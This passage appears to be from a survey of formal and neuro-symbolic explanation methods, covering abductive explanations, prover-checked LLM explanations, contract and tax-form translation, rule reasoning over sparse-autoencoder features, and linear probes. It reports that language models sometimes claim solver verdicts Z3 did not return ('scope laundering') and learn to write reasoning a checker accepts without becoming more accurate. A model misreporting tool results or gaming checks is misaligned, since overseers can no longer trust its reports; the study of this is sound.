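Checking such an explanation is co-NP-complete for the restricted languages that Papi and colleagues study. To find the best explanations, they suggest listing every ontology term that applies to the case and testing every combination, which is about a million for twenty terms. They report no experiments. Papi's *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, published in March 2026, describes the framework as early work. The published results require features with finitely many values and an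 ontology without facts about individuals, but Papi is working on richer languages.

### How large a learner the proofs can handle

Another way to shorten explanations is to give up certainty. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for a set of features that gives the output with a probability above a chosen threshold. For decision trees, such a set can be found in polynomial time if it only has to be locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed. For models that are arbitrary logical circuits, even deciding whether a small enough set exists is far harder than the problems ordinary solvers handle. With a threshold of 95 percent, the rule about dead trees would also qualify if only 2 percent of dead trees were birches.

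Domain rules can help explainers that do not attempt a proof. Some explainers work by sampling altered inputs, and *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black-Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) lets users restrict those inputs. Its program, CLIME, guarantees that every sample obeys the user's constraint. CLIME needs only the model's outputs, so the model's size is less of an obstacle.

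Network size matters a great deal for full proofs. The largest networks that Yu and colleagues tested had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. On the Adult data, which has 65 input features, such a network has about 7,000 weights.

By 2025 and 2026, researchers could produce proofs for convolutional networks with thousands of neurons that classify small images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. These proofs are usually weaker because they assume that the pixels outside the explanation stay close to their original values. Formally, this assumption is another constraint φ, and it shortens abductive explanations for the same reason a domain rule does. But it is based on closeness to one image, not knowledge of the domain, so the proof does not cover a very different image that shares the cited pixels. These methods are still far from handling language models with billions of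 weights.

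## Rebuilding a derivation for a language model's answer

The learners in the earlier sections output a label from a fixed list, but a language model outputs text. De Boer, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Design Patterns for Generative Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, extend van Harmelen and ten Teije's catalogue to such models and class their output as data, not symbols. A reasoner can't use a sentence directly, just as it can't use pixels. The premises are often sentences too, so both they and the answer must be translated into logic before the reasoner can derive anything. Researchers usually use a language model for this translation, which is called autoformalisation.

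In Logic-LM, one of the systems that de Boer and colleagues describe, a language model translates a problem into logic, a solver works out the answer, and a language model puts the answer into words. In deductive reconstruction, the answer already exists and the reasoner has to find a derivation of it.

### From an explanation to a theorem

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, present Explanation-Refiner, a program that tests and repairs explanations in ordinary language. Its input is a premise *p*, a hypothesis *h* that states the answer, and an explanation *E* made up of one or more sentences. The explanation is valid if *p* ∪ *E* ⊨ *h*. The program works as follows:

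1. A language model translates each sentence into first-order logic. It treats an action as an object of its own, linked to whoever performs it (the agent) and whatever undergoes it (the patient). In "A woman is playing an instrument", for example, the playing becomes an object *e*, with the woman as its agent and the instrument as its patient.
2. The model rewrites the result for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The sentences of the explanation become axioms, and the premise and hypothesis form the theorem.
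3. Isabelle reports syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or an event where the theory expects a person. The model has up to three attempts to correct them.
4. The model sketches an argument in words, says which sentences it does not need, and turns the sketch into formal proof steps.
5. Isabelle checks the steps. If one fails, the program drops the unused sentences and gives the model the failed step, the error message and the sentences involved. The model rewrites the explanation, and the process starts again, for up to ten rounds.

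In one of their examples, a woman peruses a photo album while sitting in a wicker chair, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." Let *a* be the woman, *b* the album and *e* the perusing. In simplified notation, the premise supplies these facts:

Woman(*a*), PhotoAlbum(*b*), Perusing(*e*), Agent(*e*, *a*), Patient(*e*, *b*)

The goal is ∃*x*, *y*: Lady(*x*) ∧ Book(*y*) ∧ With(*x*, *y*).

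The original explanation is that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. Most readers would accept this, but the proof fails because the explanation doesn't state that a woman is a lady. The model then generates two sentences: a woman can be called a lady, and a photo album is a type of book. These give Lady(*a*) and Book(*b*), but not the "with" relation between them, so the proof fails again. In the next round the model adds that a woman who peruses a photo album is with a book, and Isabelle accepts the proof.

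After the step failed, the model added a missing premise, which is a form of abduction. As with the overlooked sink, many premises would restore the conclusion, and the one the model added is poor. This premise nearly repeats the inference it should explain, and it makes the sentence about photo albums superfluous because it already supplies a book. A better premise would be that whoever peruses something is with it, which gives With(*a*, *b*) and also applies to newspapers.

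### How many explanations passed

Quan and colleagues used 100 items from each of three data sets. Each e-SNLI item has one explanatory sentence, as in the example above. QASC and WorldTree contain multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, with typically two explanatory sentences per question in QASC and up to 16 in WorldTree. People wrote all the initial explanations, and the hypothesis always stated the data set's correct answer. The experiments therefore measure how well models can repair human explanations of correct answers, not how well they can explain answers that a model gave.

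*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. The model now identifies the subject and object of each sentence before translating it. If Isabelle's automatic provers find no proof, the model lists the basic statements in the explanation and the implications between them, and a program derives further implications. For example, if rain makes the grass wet and wet grass keeps children indoors, then rain keeps children indoors. The model builds its next proof sketch from this list.

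The table shows the share of valid explanations before and after refinement.

| Method and language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| 2024 method, GPT-4o | 31% → 71% | 4% → 26% | 2% → 13% |
| 2025 method, GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| 2024 method, Deepseek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| 2025 method, Deepseek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

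The 2024 experiments needed about five rounds on average. With Deepseek-V3, the 2025 method needed 1.5 rounds on e-SNLI, 2.5 on QASC and 3.6 on WorldTree, compared with 2.8, 3.7 and 4.5 for the older method. The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the direct comparison, because the older method did much worse when the researchers reran it with GPT-4o than it had with GPT-4 a year earlier. Compared with those GPT-4 results, the new method with GPT-4o gains 5, 24 and 19 percentage points, instead of 18, 53 and 43.

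When the researchers told GPT-4o only whether a proof had succeeded, and left out the details of any failure, the share of valid WorldTree explanations fell from 56 to 17 percent.

Many proofs failed at first because of syntax errors in the translation, so the low starting figures do not mean that nearly all the human explanations were bad. In the 2024 study, Llama2-70b refined only 7 percent of the e-SNLI explanations when it did all the work, but 65 percent when GPT-4 took over the translation. The prover, Isabelle, may also return different verdicts on the same theory, so *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which reuses this approach, takes a majority vote over several runs.

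### Translation errors that a prover cannot detect

A prover can detect a missing bracket, but it can't check the translation against the original sentence. If the model translates "some animals are mammals" as "all animals are mammals", the error may make the proof easier to complete.

The 2025 method has two safeguards. First, a language model checks the quantifiers ("all" and "some") against world knowledge. Second, the program replaces the theorem's conclusion with "false" and runs the provers again. If they find a proof, the axioms contradict each other, so a proof from them does not support the original conclusion.

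Quan and colleagues tested the first safeguard by removing it. With Deepseek-V3, the share of explanations that passed hardly changed, and on two of the three data sets it rose slightly. But people who checked samples of 100 translations found quantifier errors in 16 percent for e-SNLI, 35 percent for QASC and 38 percent for WorldTree, more than with the safeguard in place. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of translation quality.

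The researchers also measured quality automatically, by turning each formula back into English with fixed rules and computing how similar the result was to the original sentence. The new method averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60 on the three data sets, and the old one averaged 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42. A translation can score high on this measure even if it leaves out part of the sentence. In their example, a translation of "The boy is inside of the building" that omits the building still scores 0.81, which is above all of these averages.

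Another remedy is to translate the same text several times and have a solver check whether the versions are equivalent. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for translating statutes into a formal language, cites 99 percent soundness for this technique outside the legal domain. The check cannot catch a mistake that all the versions share.

### Checking the model's own reasoning

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model's answer and the reasoning steps the model wrote before it. A program translates the steps into logic one at a time and passes each to a solver called Z3, which checks whether the step follows from what came before, contradicts it, or does neither. In the last case, a language model searches the question, a source document or common sense for a premise that would support the step. If it finds none that works, the program marks the step as ungrounded.

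In their example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The model's second step is that Charlie is at most 18. This does not follow from the first step, so the program adds the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. According to the document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie qualifies.

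If the model had written "at most 15", the solver could neither prove nor refute the step, because an age of 14 satisfies both that statement and this premise. Feng and colleagues say the solver would have reported a contradiction, but that would require a lower bound on Charlie's age, which everybody knows but the translation leaves out.

They tested the program on answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave to artificial logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). For comparison, they adapted Explanation-Refiner to work on the same answers.

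| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Answers that pass, Explanation-Refiner | 14.8% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Answers that pass, VeriCoT | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Passing answers that are correct, VeriCoT | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |

A derivation that passes the check is good evidence of a correct answer on the puzzles, but on the biomedical questions it is only slightly better than having no check. A failure is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On the tax questions, about five in six correct answers had no derivation that passed, most often because the program could not ground a step.

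The researchers also showed the model its failed checks and let it revise its reasoning. The model mostly learned to write reasoning that the checker accepts. The share of answers that passed rose to 60.1, 33.4 and 25.2 percent, but the share of correct answers fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rose by only 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two tasks.

### Contracts

Legal text is a harder test of translation because lawyers rely on assumptions that no contract spells out. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied statements about real confidentiality agreements. They relabelled the statements by strict logic, marking a statement as neutral if the clause neither entails nor contradicts it. This changed 71 statements to neutral that the original annotators had marked as following from the contract. For example, a clause that covers all information "regardless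 of the way or form in which it is disclosed" does not strictly entail that confidential information may include spoken information, because nothing states that speech is such a form.

Five language models translated the clauses and statements into logic. Wang and colleagues ran Z3 on each translation and also asked the model to run the solver and report a verdict. All five models sometimes reported that the statement followed from the clause or contradicted it when Z3 returned "neutral". The researchers call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding translations that failed to run lowers the rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 28.6 percent.

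However, the models' verdicts were more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for the solver using its translations. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 64.2 and 45.3 percent. This is probably because a model can use the wording of the contract when its translation is bad, whereas the solver has only the translation. Some translations did not run, and others contained invented axioms. One translation of a clause that only obliged the parties to return materials on request added axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract.

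Wang and colleagues suggest asking lawyers about the gaps. A solver would compute the smallest set of extra assumptions needed to turn "neutral" into a definite verdict, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the example about spoken information, the lawyer would only have to decide whether speech counts as disclosure.

### Tax forms

Tax forms leave less to interpretation, since their instructions tell ordinary taxpayers how to fill in each cell. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 26 forms into a program of more than 10,000 lines. Each cell has its own function, so a reader can trace a result back to the instructions. For example, the function for state and local taxes in 2025 caps the deduction at $40,000 minus 30 percent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A single taxpayer with an income of $550,000 who paid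 $30,000 in these taxes can therefore deduct $25,000.

Their system runs the program on sample returns whose cell values are all known. When a cell is wrong, the language model rewrites that cell's function. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written independently. The table shows the share of returns with no errors. "Self-debugging" means that the model revised the program using feedback from running it, without cell-by-cell repair.

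| Language model | Model alone | Model with web search | Program, first draft | Program, self-debugging | Program, cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not given | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

The paper reports 51 test returns, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the models alone and 40 for the programs, so comparisons across the table are approximate. The programs' advantage is still far too large to be an accident. Cell-by-cell repair explains little of it, since self-debugging did as well or better for six of the seven models in the study. The exception was GPT-5.5, which reached 95 percent with cell-by-cell repair and 37.5 percent with self-debugging.

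Translation improved quickly between GPT-5.5, whose first draft got only 17.5 percent of returns right, and GPT-6. But as Han and colleagues acknowledge, agreement on a few dozen returns does not prove that the program matches the instructions for every taxpayer. The program also replaces the model's answer instead of explaining it. If a model working alone had allowed the taxpayer above to deduct $30,000, the program would show that the deduction was wrong, but not where the model's mistake came from.

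### Rules over a model's internal features

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, take their facts from inside the model, much as mapping networks do for image classifiers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as bridges. The method has three stages:

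1. From labelled text, a program finds the features that best distinguish a concept. It may use a single feature, a weighted group, or a small decision tree over several features. It also sets a threshold for each concept.
2. While the language model processes new text, every concept above its threshold becomes a true proposition.
3. A rule engine applies the user's rules to these propositions until nothing new follows. From "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", for example, one rule derives "Golden Gate Bridge", even if no feature represents that bridge.

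The program can then use the conclusions to steer the model. It adds the direction that represents a derived concept to the model's activations to make the model more likely to write about that concept, or subtracts the direction to suppress it.

Helff and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using three benchmarks. In PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from given rules, which takes one, three or five steps of reasoning. In Rail2Country, it must match the colours of a train's wagons to a country's flag, and a harder version replaces "red" with phrases such as "like a tomato". ProverQA contains logic problems in more natural language. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

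| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama with rules | Gemma 2 9B with rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, colours described | 29.7 | 62.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

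The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the researchers entered each problem's rules into the rule engine, while GPT-4o had to read them in the text and apply them itself. That accuracy holds up over five steps is unsurprising, since a rule engine does not introduce errors as it chains rules together. The results on texts that describe colours instead of naming them are more impressive, because the program had learned its concepts only from texts that name the colours.

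The fourth task was to recognise unsafe text in 14 categories, using rules such as "terrorism implies unsafe". Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe examples, was 57.9 percent with the single most active feature and 83.0 percent with decision trees over several features. This gain comes from better detection, and the rules contribute little. Detection remained weak for vague categories, at 62.0 percent for misinformation and 64.8 percent for non-violent unethical behaviour.

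### Three things a proof may show

A successful proof may show that the answer follows from the premises, that the premises are true, or that the model used them, and each of these claims needs a separate test.

| Method | Does the answer follow? | Are the premises true? | Did the model use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner and its successor | Isabelle checks | People checked the refined explanations in 2024 | Not tested |
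| VeriCoT | Z3 checks | A language model judges each premise | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues' contract study | Z3 checks | Not tested for the added axioms | A mismatch with Z3 exposes some cases where it did not |
| Han and colleagues' tax program | The program computes the answer | Tests compare results with accountants' returns | Not applicable, since the program replaces the model |
| ActivationReasoning | The rule engine derives it | Users supply the rules, and labelled data test the detectors | Only for answers that the program steers |

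A prover can show that an answer follows from its premises, but only as they were translated into logic. The premises can still be false when the proof is valid. Among the explanations that GPT-4 had refined for QASC, 1.82 percent contained a false sentence. A typical error was the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. In VeriCoT, a language model judged the commonsense premises for the tax questions and accepted 83.9 percent of them. Its approval is weaker evidence than a proof, because it is another language model's judgment.

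A proof from true premises is not enough to answer the third question. In the contract study, a verdict that agrees with the solver may still be a guess, although one that contradicts it cannot have come from running the solver correctly. Steering provides more direct evidence, because the rule engine's conclusion changes the activations from which the model writes its answer. That evidence applies to the steered answer and does not explain why the same model got half of the PrOntoQA questions wrong without steering.

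## Whether a reconstructed explanation gives the learner's own reasons

A derivation can be valid and start from true premises even if the learner never used those premises. Researchers who built expert systems met an early version of this problem. They could print every step of a program's reasoning, but some chose to give users a different argument.

### Why expert systems needed a second argument

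MYCIN could list the rules behind a conclusion, but a long chain of such rules is very hard to turn into a coherent argument, as Lacave and Díez observe in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004).

Wick and Thompson (1989) argued that a trace of the program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it, not the people who use it. A useful explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning and add further knowledge of the domain. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they treat explanation as a problem that needs a solver of its own. Their system, Rex, leaves the expert system unchanged and works in four steps:

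1. The expert system solves the problem and passes on clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explanation has to account for.
3. An explanation module searches separate knowledge of the domain for a causal chain from the data to the conclusion.
4. A final module turns the chain into text.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey, describes this as mapping the program's execution onto a textbook representation of the domain. Suppose an expert system concludes that a car won't start because of a corroded battery terminal. Its trace might have forty steps, many of them about which question to ask next. The filter keeps the conclusion and two observations: the starter motor only clicks, and the headlights dim when the driver turns the key. Textbook knowledge then connects them. Corrosion adds electrical resistance, so the voltage drops when the starter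 motor draws a large current, and the motor and headlights both get too little power. The expert system may have no rule about resistance, only a rule of thumb that clicks and dim lights usually mean a bad terminal.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compares this to how human experts explain their work. Experts forget many details of how they solved a problem. When asked, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that the freedom to do this may be one reason human explanations are so good.

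Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, object that Rex has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to rebuild the argument, such as finding causal chains. Their own program, which recommends defences for computer systems, fills in a second, simpler model of the domain while it reasons. For example, the reasoner uses a single relation with five parts to link a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so, and whatever would cancel its effect. The model for explanations records only that the defence prevents the damage. Filling in this model during reasoning ties the explanation to the actual run of the program, but it requires a program that reasons in symbols, and a trained network has no such steps to copy.

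### An explainer without a trace

According to Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Rex lets its users choose how closely the explanation follows the trace. Their own program, RIETO, does not use a trace at all. It explains plans for lathes, machines that rotate a piece of metal against a cutting tool. If a user asks why a plan sets the cutting speed to 500, RIETO proceeds as follows:

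1. It collects every rule with a conclusion about cutting speed.
2. It keeps the rules whose conditions the case meets.
3. Of these, it keeps the rules whose conclusions agree with the plan.
4. It shows the user the most specific rule that is left.

If no rule passes the third step, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the speed and lists the rules that recommend a different one. A reconstructed explanation can therefore include reasons against an answer, unlike a trace, which contains only the reasons that produced it.

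Kühn and Birk acknowledge that the third step favours the plan. Suppose one rule recommends a speed below 600 for cast iron, and a more specific rule recommends a speed below 400 for rough cuts in cast iron. If the plan sets 500 for a rough cut, the third step discards the more specific rule before the fourth step can prefer it. The user sees only the rule that supports the plan and has to ask "why not 350?" to discover the conflict. RIETO then compares the rules for and against both speeds.

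### Two learners, one explanation

Kühn and Birk ask whether such an explanation deceives the user, since the program may not have applied the knowledge shown. The same question arises for trained networks in van Harmelen and ten Teije's design. Van Bekkum and colleagues, who revised that design, emphasise that the justification is "unrelated to the inner workings of the black box". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output.

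The objection has a precise form. Let *f* be the learner, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the cases under examination, and *K* the background knowledge. An explainer that works from outputs alone computes some function

*E*(*K*, (*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)), …, (*x*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ))).

Let *g* be a second learner with *g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) for every *i*. The explainer receives the same input for *g* as for *f*, so it returns the same explanation. If the two learners reached their outputs for different reasons, the explanation cannot correctly state the reasons of both. A better reasoner or a richer ontology would not help, because the explanation would still be the same for both learners.

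This argument does not prove that the explanation is false of *f*. The word "unrelated" is too strong if it means that the explanation never matches the learner's grounds. The explanation may match them, but the explainer has no evidence that it does.

An explainer that can query the learner on further cases has more evidence, because *g* must then agree with *f* on those cases too. But some differences in method never show up in the outputs. For example, one program might test whether a whole number is divisible by 6 by dividing by 6 and checking the remainder, while another checks that the number is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. For 12, "it is even, and its digits add up to 3" is a sound argument for the answer "yes", but only the second program took those steps. Because the programs agree on every number, one can tell them apart only by looking inside them.

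### A horse classifier that responds to a watermark

Suppose a picture agency prints a watermark on all its photographs of horses. A classifier trained on 100 of these and 100 unwatermarked photographs of cars learns to output "horse" whenever the watermark is present. Another classifier, trained elsewhere, outputs "horse" for anything with hooves and a mane. Both label all 200 photographs correctly.

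An annotator has recorded the contents of each photograph, and a small ontology states that an animal with hooves and a mane is a horse:

Animal ⊓ ∃hasPart.Hoof ⊓ ∃hasPart.Mane ⊑ Horse

For one of the horses, *a*, the facts are that *a* is an animal and has a hoof, *h*, and a mane, *m*, as parts. Together with the axiom, these facts entail Horse(*a*). This derivation serves as the explanation for both classifiers, although it describes only the second one.

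| Photograph | Output of the watermark classifier | Output of the hoof-and-mane classifier | Can the reasoner derive "horse"? | In the collection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with watermark | horse | horse | yes | yes |
| Car without watermark | car | car | no | yes |
| Horse without watermark | car | horse | yes | no |
| Car with watermark | horse | car | no | no |

The derivation and the watermark classifier disagree only on photographs outside the collection. Concept induction would have the same problem as the rules about coughs, because manes and watermarks always occur together in this collection.

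### When a sound argument is enough

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare their justifications to the reasons people sometimes look for only after making a choice, when they have to explain it. If we accept such reasons from people, perhaps we should accept them from a separate reasoner too.

Kühn and Birk give a more specific defence, which depends on who is asking. Developers who want to verify that a program uses its knowledge correctly need the trace, while end users mainly need to judge the proposed solution. Kühn and Birk distinguish the solution that works best in practice, the one the program proposes, and the one the explainer can support with the most convincing arguments. The explainer misleads users if the solution it can best support is far from the one that works best in practice. How far that solution is from the program's proposal matters less to users.

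This defence works for a single label. If the premises about hooves and mane are true and the derivation is valid, the animal is a horse. A user who only wanted to know what the photograph shows has the right answer, even though the classifier used the watermark.

A user who has read 100 explanations about hooves and manes will expect the classifier to recognise a horse in a farmer's own snapshot, but the classifier will output "car" because the snapshot has no watermark. Each derivation supported one label, so even all 100 together are no evidence about how the classifier treats horses without a watermark.

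For some decisions, the actual grounds matter even in a single case. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses everyone from a certain district, and one applicant from that district also has a low income. If the lender's policy is to refuse people with low incomes, a reasoner can derive the refusal from the policy and the applicant's income. The argument is sound, but it hides the discrimination. It could also mislead the applicant into thinking a pay rise would help, when the classifier would still refuse the loan.

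The comparison with people is also weak. Wick's experts start from a partial memory of what they did, and Rex starts from clues about the program's run, but an explainer that receives only outputs has nothing comparable. People can also hold each other to the reasons they give. A doctor who justifies a test by the patient's age should order it for the next patient of that age, and colleagues will notice if the doctor doesn't. When a separate reasoner explains a learner's output, nothing requires the learner's later outputs to fit that explanation.

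Kühn and Birk also assume, without testing it, that the explainer's preferred solution is usually better than the planning program's. They reason that RIETO can apply all the relevant knowledge to one detail of the plan, while the planning program has to leave some of it out to find any plan.

Still, a failed attempt to reconstruct an argument can help an auditor. Wick suggests that trying to justify rules a program has learned from experience may point to exceptions the program missed. A photograph of a car with a watermark would be such an exception, because the classifier outputs "horse" and the reasoner finds neither hooves nor a mane. The auditor would find this exception only if someone included such a photograph in the test.

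### What the learner's internal state adds

The argument about *f* and *g* assumes that the explainer receives only outputs. An explainer that also reads activations can give different explanations for two learners with identical outputs, so the argument in its simplest form doesn't apply to it. It may still explain the watermark classifier incorrectly.

Suppose a user trains a mapping network on the same 200 photographs to detect manes from that classifier's activations. Every photograph with a mane has a watermark and no other photograph does, so the mapping network can reach perfect accuracy by responding to the watermark's trace in the activations. A second mapping network can "detect" hooves in the same way. The reasoner again derives "horse" from hooves and a mane. The explanation is still false, even though the facts now come from inside the classifier.

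Encoding the learner in logic gives a firmer result. Suppose the watermark classifier takes yes-or-no features, including hooves, mane and watermark. Without domain rules, the only abductive explanation for the output "horse" is the watermark. The proof shows that the watermark guarantees this output and that hooves and a mane do not.

Domain rules can undo this advantage, because with them an explanation can contain features that the learner ignores. A program that mines rules from the 200 records will find that everything with a mane has a watermark, so "has a mane" also becomes a correct abductive explanation.

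Even a proof without domain rules concerns only which inputs lead to which outputs. An abductive explanation is defined without reference to the steps in between, so the two programs for divisibility by 6 would have the same explanations.

| What the explainer uses | What a correct explanation establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and domain knowledge | The output follows from the premises | Whether the learner used any of the premises |
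| Activations as well | The activations also carry information that goes with the cited concepts | Whether this information concerns the concepts themselves, and whether it affects the output |
| A logical encoding of the learner | The cited features guarantee the output for every permitted input | Which steps the learner took and, if there are domain rules, whether it uses the cited features |

### Removing a concept and watching the output

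Researchers can test whether a learner uses a concept by removing only that concept and seeing whether the output changes. The watermark classifier switches to "car" when someone erases the watermark from a photograph of a horse, but it still outputs "horse" when they erase the hooves and mane instead. Each result is evidence against the derivation.

In a similar test, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite slid grey squares across images of trains, but they recorded the output of the mapping networks rather than that of the main network. The maps therefore don't show whether the main network's decision depends on a given wagon.

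Erasing a feature from the input to test whether the learner uses it can mislead in two ways. First, the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image provides a comparison. Second, the image may contain another feature that is enough to produce the same output. If a classifier outputs "horse" for either a watermark or a mane, erasing only one of them from an image with both changes nothing, although the classifier uses both. The tester has to erase them together as well as separately.

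The concept can also be taken out of the activations, which avoids editing the image. A linear probe, such as a single-neuron mapping network, assigns one weight to each activation. Divided by their length, the weights form a direction **v** of length 1. If **z** is the list of activations for an image, the probe's score depends on the product **v**·**z**. To remove the concept, the tester computes

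**z**′ = **z** − (**v**·**z**)**v**

and runs the rest of the learner on **z**′. Since **v**·**v** = 1, the product **v**·**z**′ is 0, and everything at right angles to **v** stays the same.

This test depends on the direction being right. Suppose the watermark classifier has just two activations, the first for the watermark and the second for a mane, and outputs "horse" if the first is above 0.5. Horses with a watermark have activations (1, 1), and cars without one have (0, 0). A probe for manes that places its boundary midway between these points gives both activations equal weight, so **v** is about (0.71, 0.71).

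For a horse with a watermark, **v**·**z** is about 1.41, and removing the supposed mane concept leaves (0, 0). The classifier switches to "car", so the tester wrongly concludes that it relied on the mane. Removing the correct direction for manes, (0, 1), leaves (1, 0), and the output is still "horse".

Photographs with only one of the two features would reveal the bad probe's error. An unmarked horse has the activations (0, 1) and a marked car has (1, 0). The probe gives both the same score, halfway between its scores for the original two groups, even though only the horse has a mane.

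The same caution applies to adding a concept. In the train experiments, setting the neurons for missed reinforced cars to "present" corrected nearly all the outputs. This is strong evidence that those neurons affect the output, but it does not establish whether they represent only reinforced cars.

### Accurate probes that never learned the concept

Researchers often take a probe's accuracy as evidence that it has found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet50, a widely used image network, with 148 kinds of object such as cars, dogs and buildings. For horses, their procedure would run as follows:

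1. They train an ordinary linear probe on the activations for 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. They run it on further images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing one.
3. They train a second probe to distinguish these 50 mistakes from other images without horses. No image in its training set contains a horse.
4. They test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

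Averaged over all objects, the ordinary probes were 81 percent accurate and the second probes 74 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the second probes kept 24 of the 31 percentage points above chance, even though the object never appeared in their training data.

The two probes also had similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object.

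They then generated images to match each probe's direction as closely as possible. The images for the car probe contained vegetation and pieces of road, and those for the horse probe contained grass or hay. The building probe often responded to the upper corner of a photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

The 74 percent may not all come from backgrounds. Some of the images that a probe mistakes for horses may show cows, which have similar legs and coats. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it helps to predict the concept but isn't causally necessary for it, so parts of the animal can count as well as the field around it.

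Another of their experiments supports the probes. ResNet50 distinguishes 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. The researchers computed whether a small step along the dog probe's direction would raise the probability of each class. It did so about 70 percent of the time for dog breeds and, for most other classes, close to the 50 percent expected of an irrelevant concept. The direction is therefore related to dogs, and moving along it changes the network's output. But the result depended on the layer, and several late layers showed no clear effect.

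Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also improved the probes by training them to match the object's outline, so that they have to respond in the right part of the image. The images generated for these probes showed less grass around horses and less road around cars. Outlines take more work to produce than labels, since someone has to draw them. Giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image also helped, making the building probe less likely to respond to the corner.

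An easier precaution is to choose training images that break up the usual combinations, such as horses indoors and empty fields. For the watermark classifier, these would be unmarked horses and marked cars. A user who relies on mapping networks for facts should test the networks on such images before trusting their average accuracy.

### Concepts that a model detects but does not use

A probe can find the right concept in the activations while the model's output depends on something else. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, a report quotes a toxic message and the model correctly continues with the word "removed". Even if the activations show that the message is toxic, its toxicity may not have led the model to this word.

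They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They then replaced part of the model's computation with a close approximation made of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they traced which features raised the probe's score and which raised the score of the model's next word. Finally, they removed features from one group or the other and recorded both the probe's score and the next word. The table shows the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

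| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next word only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
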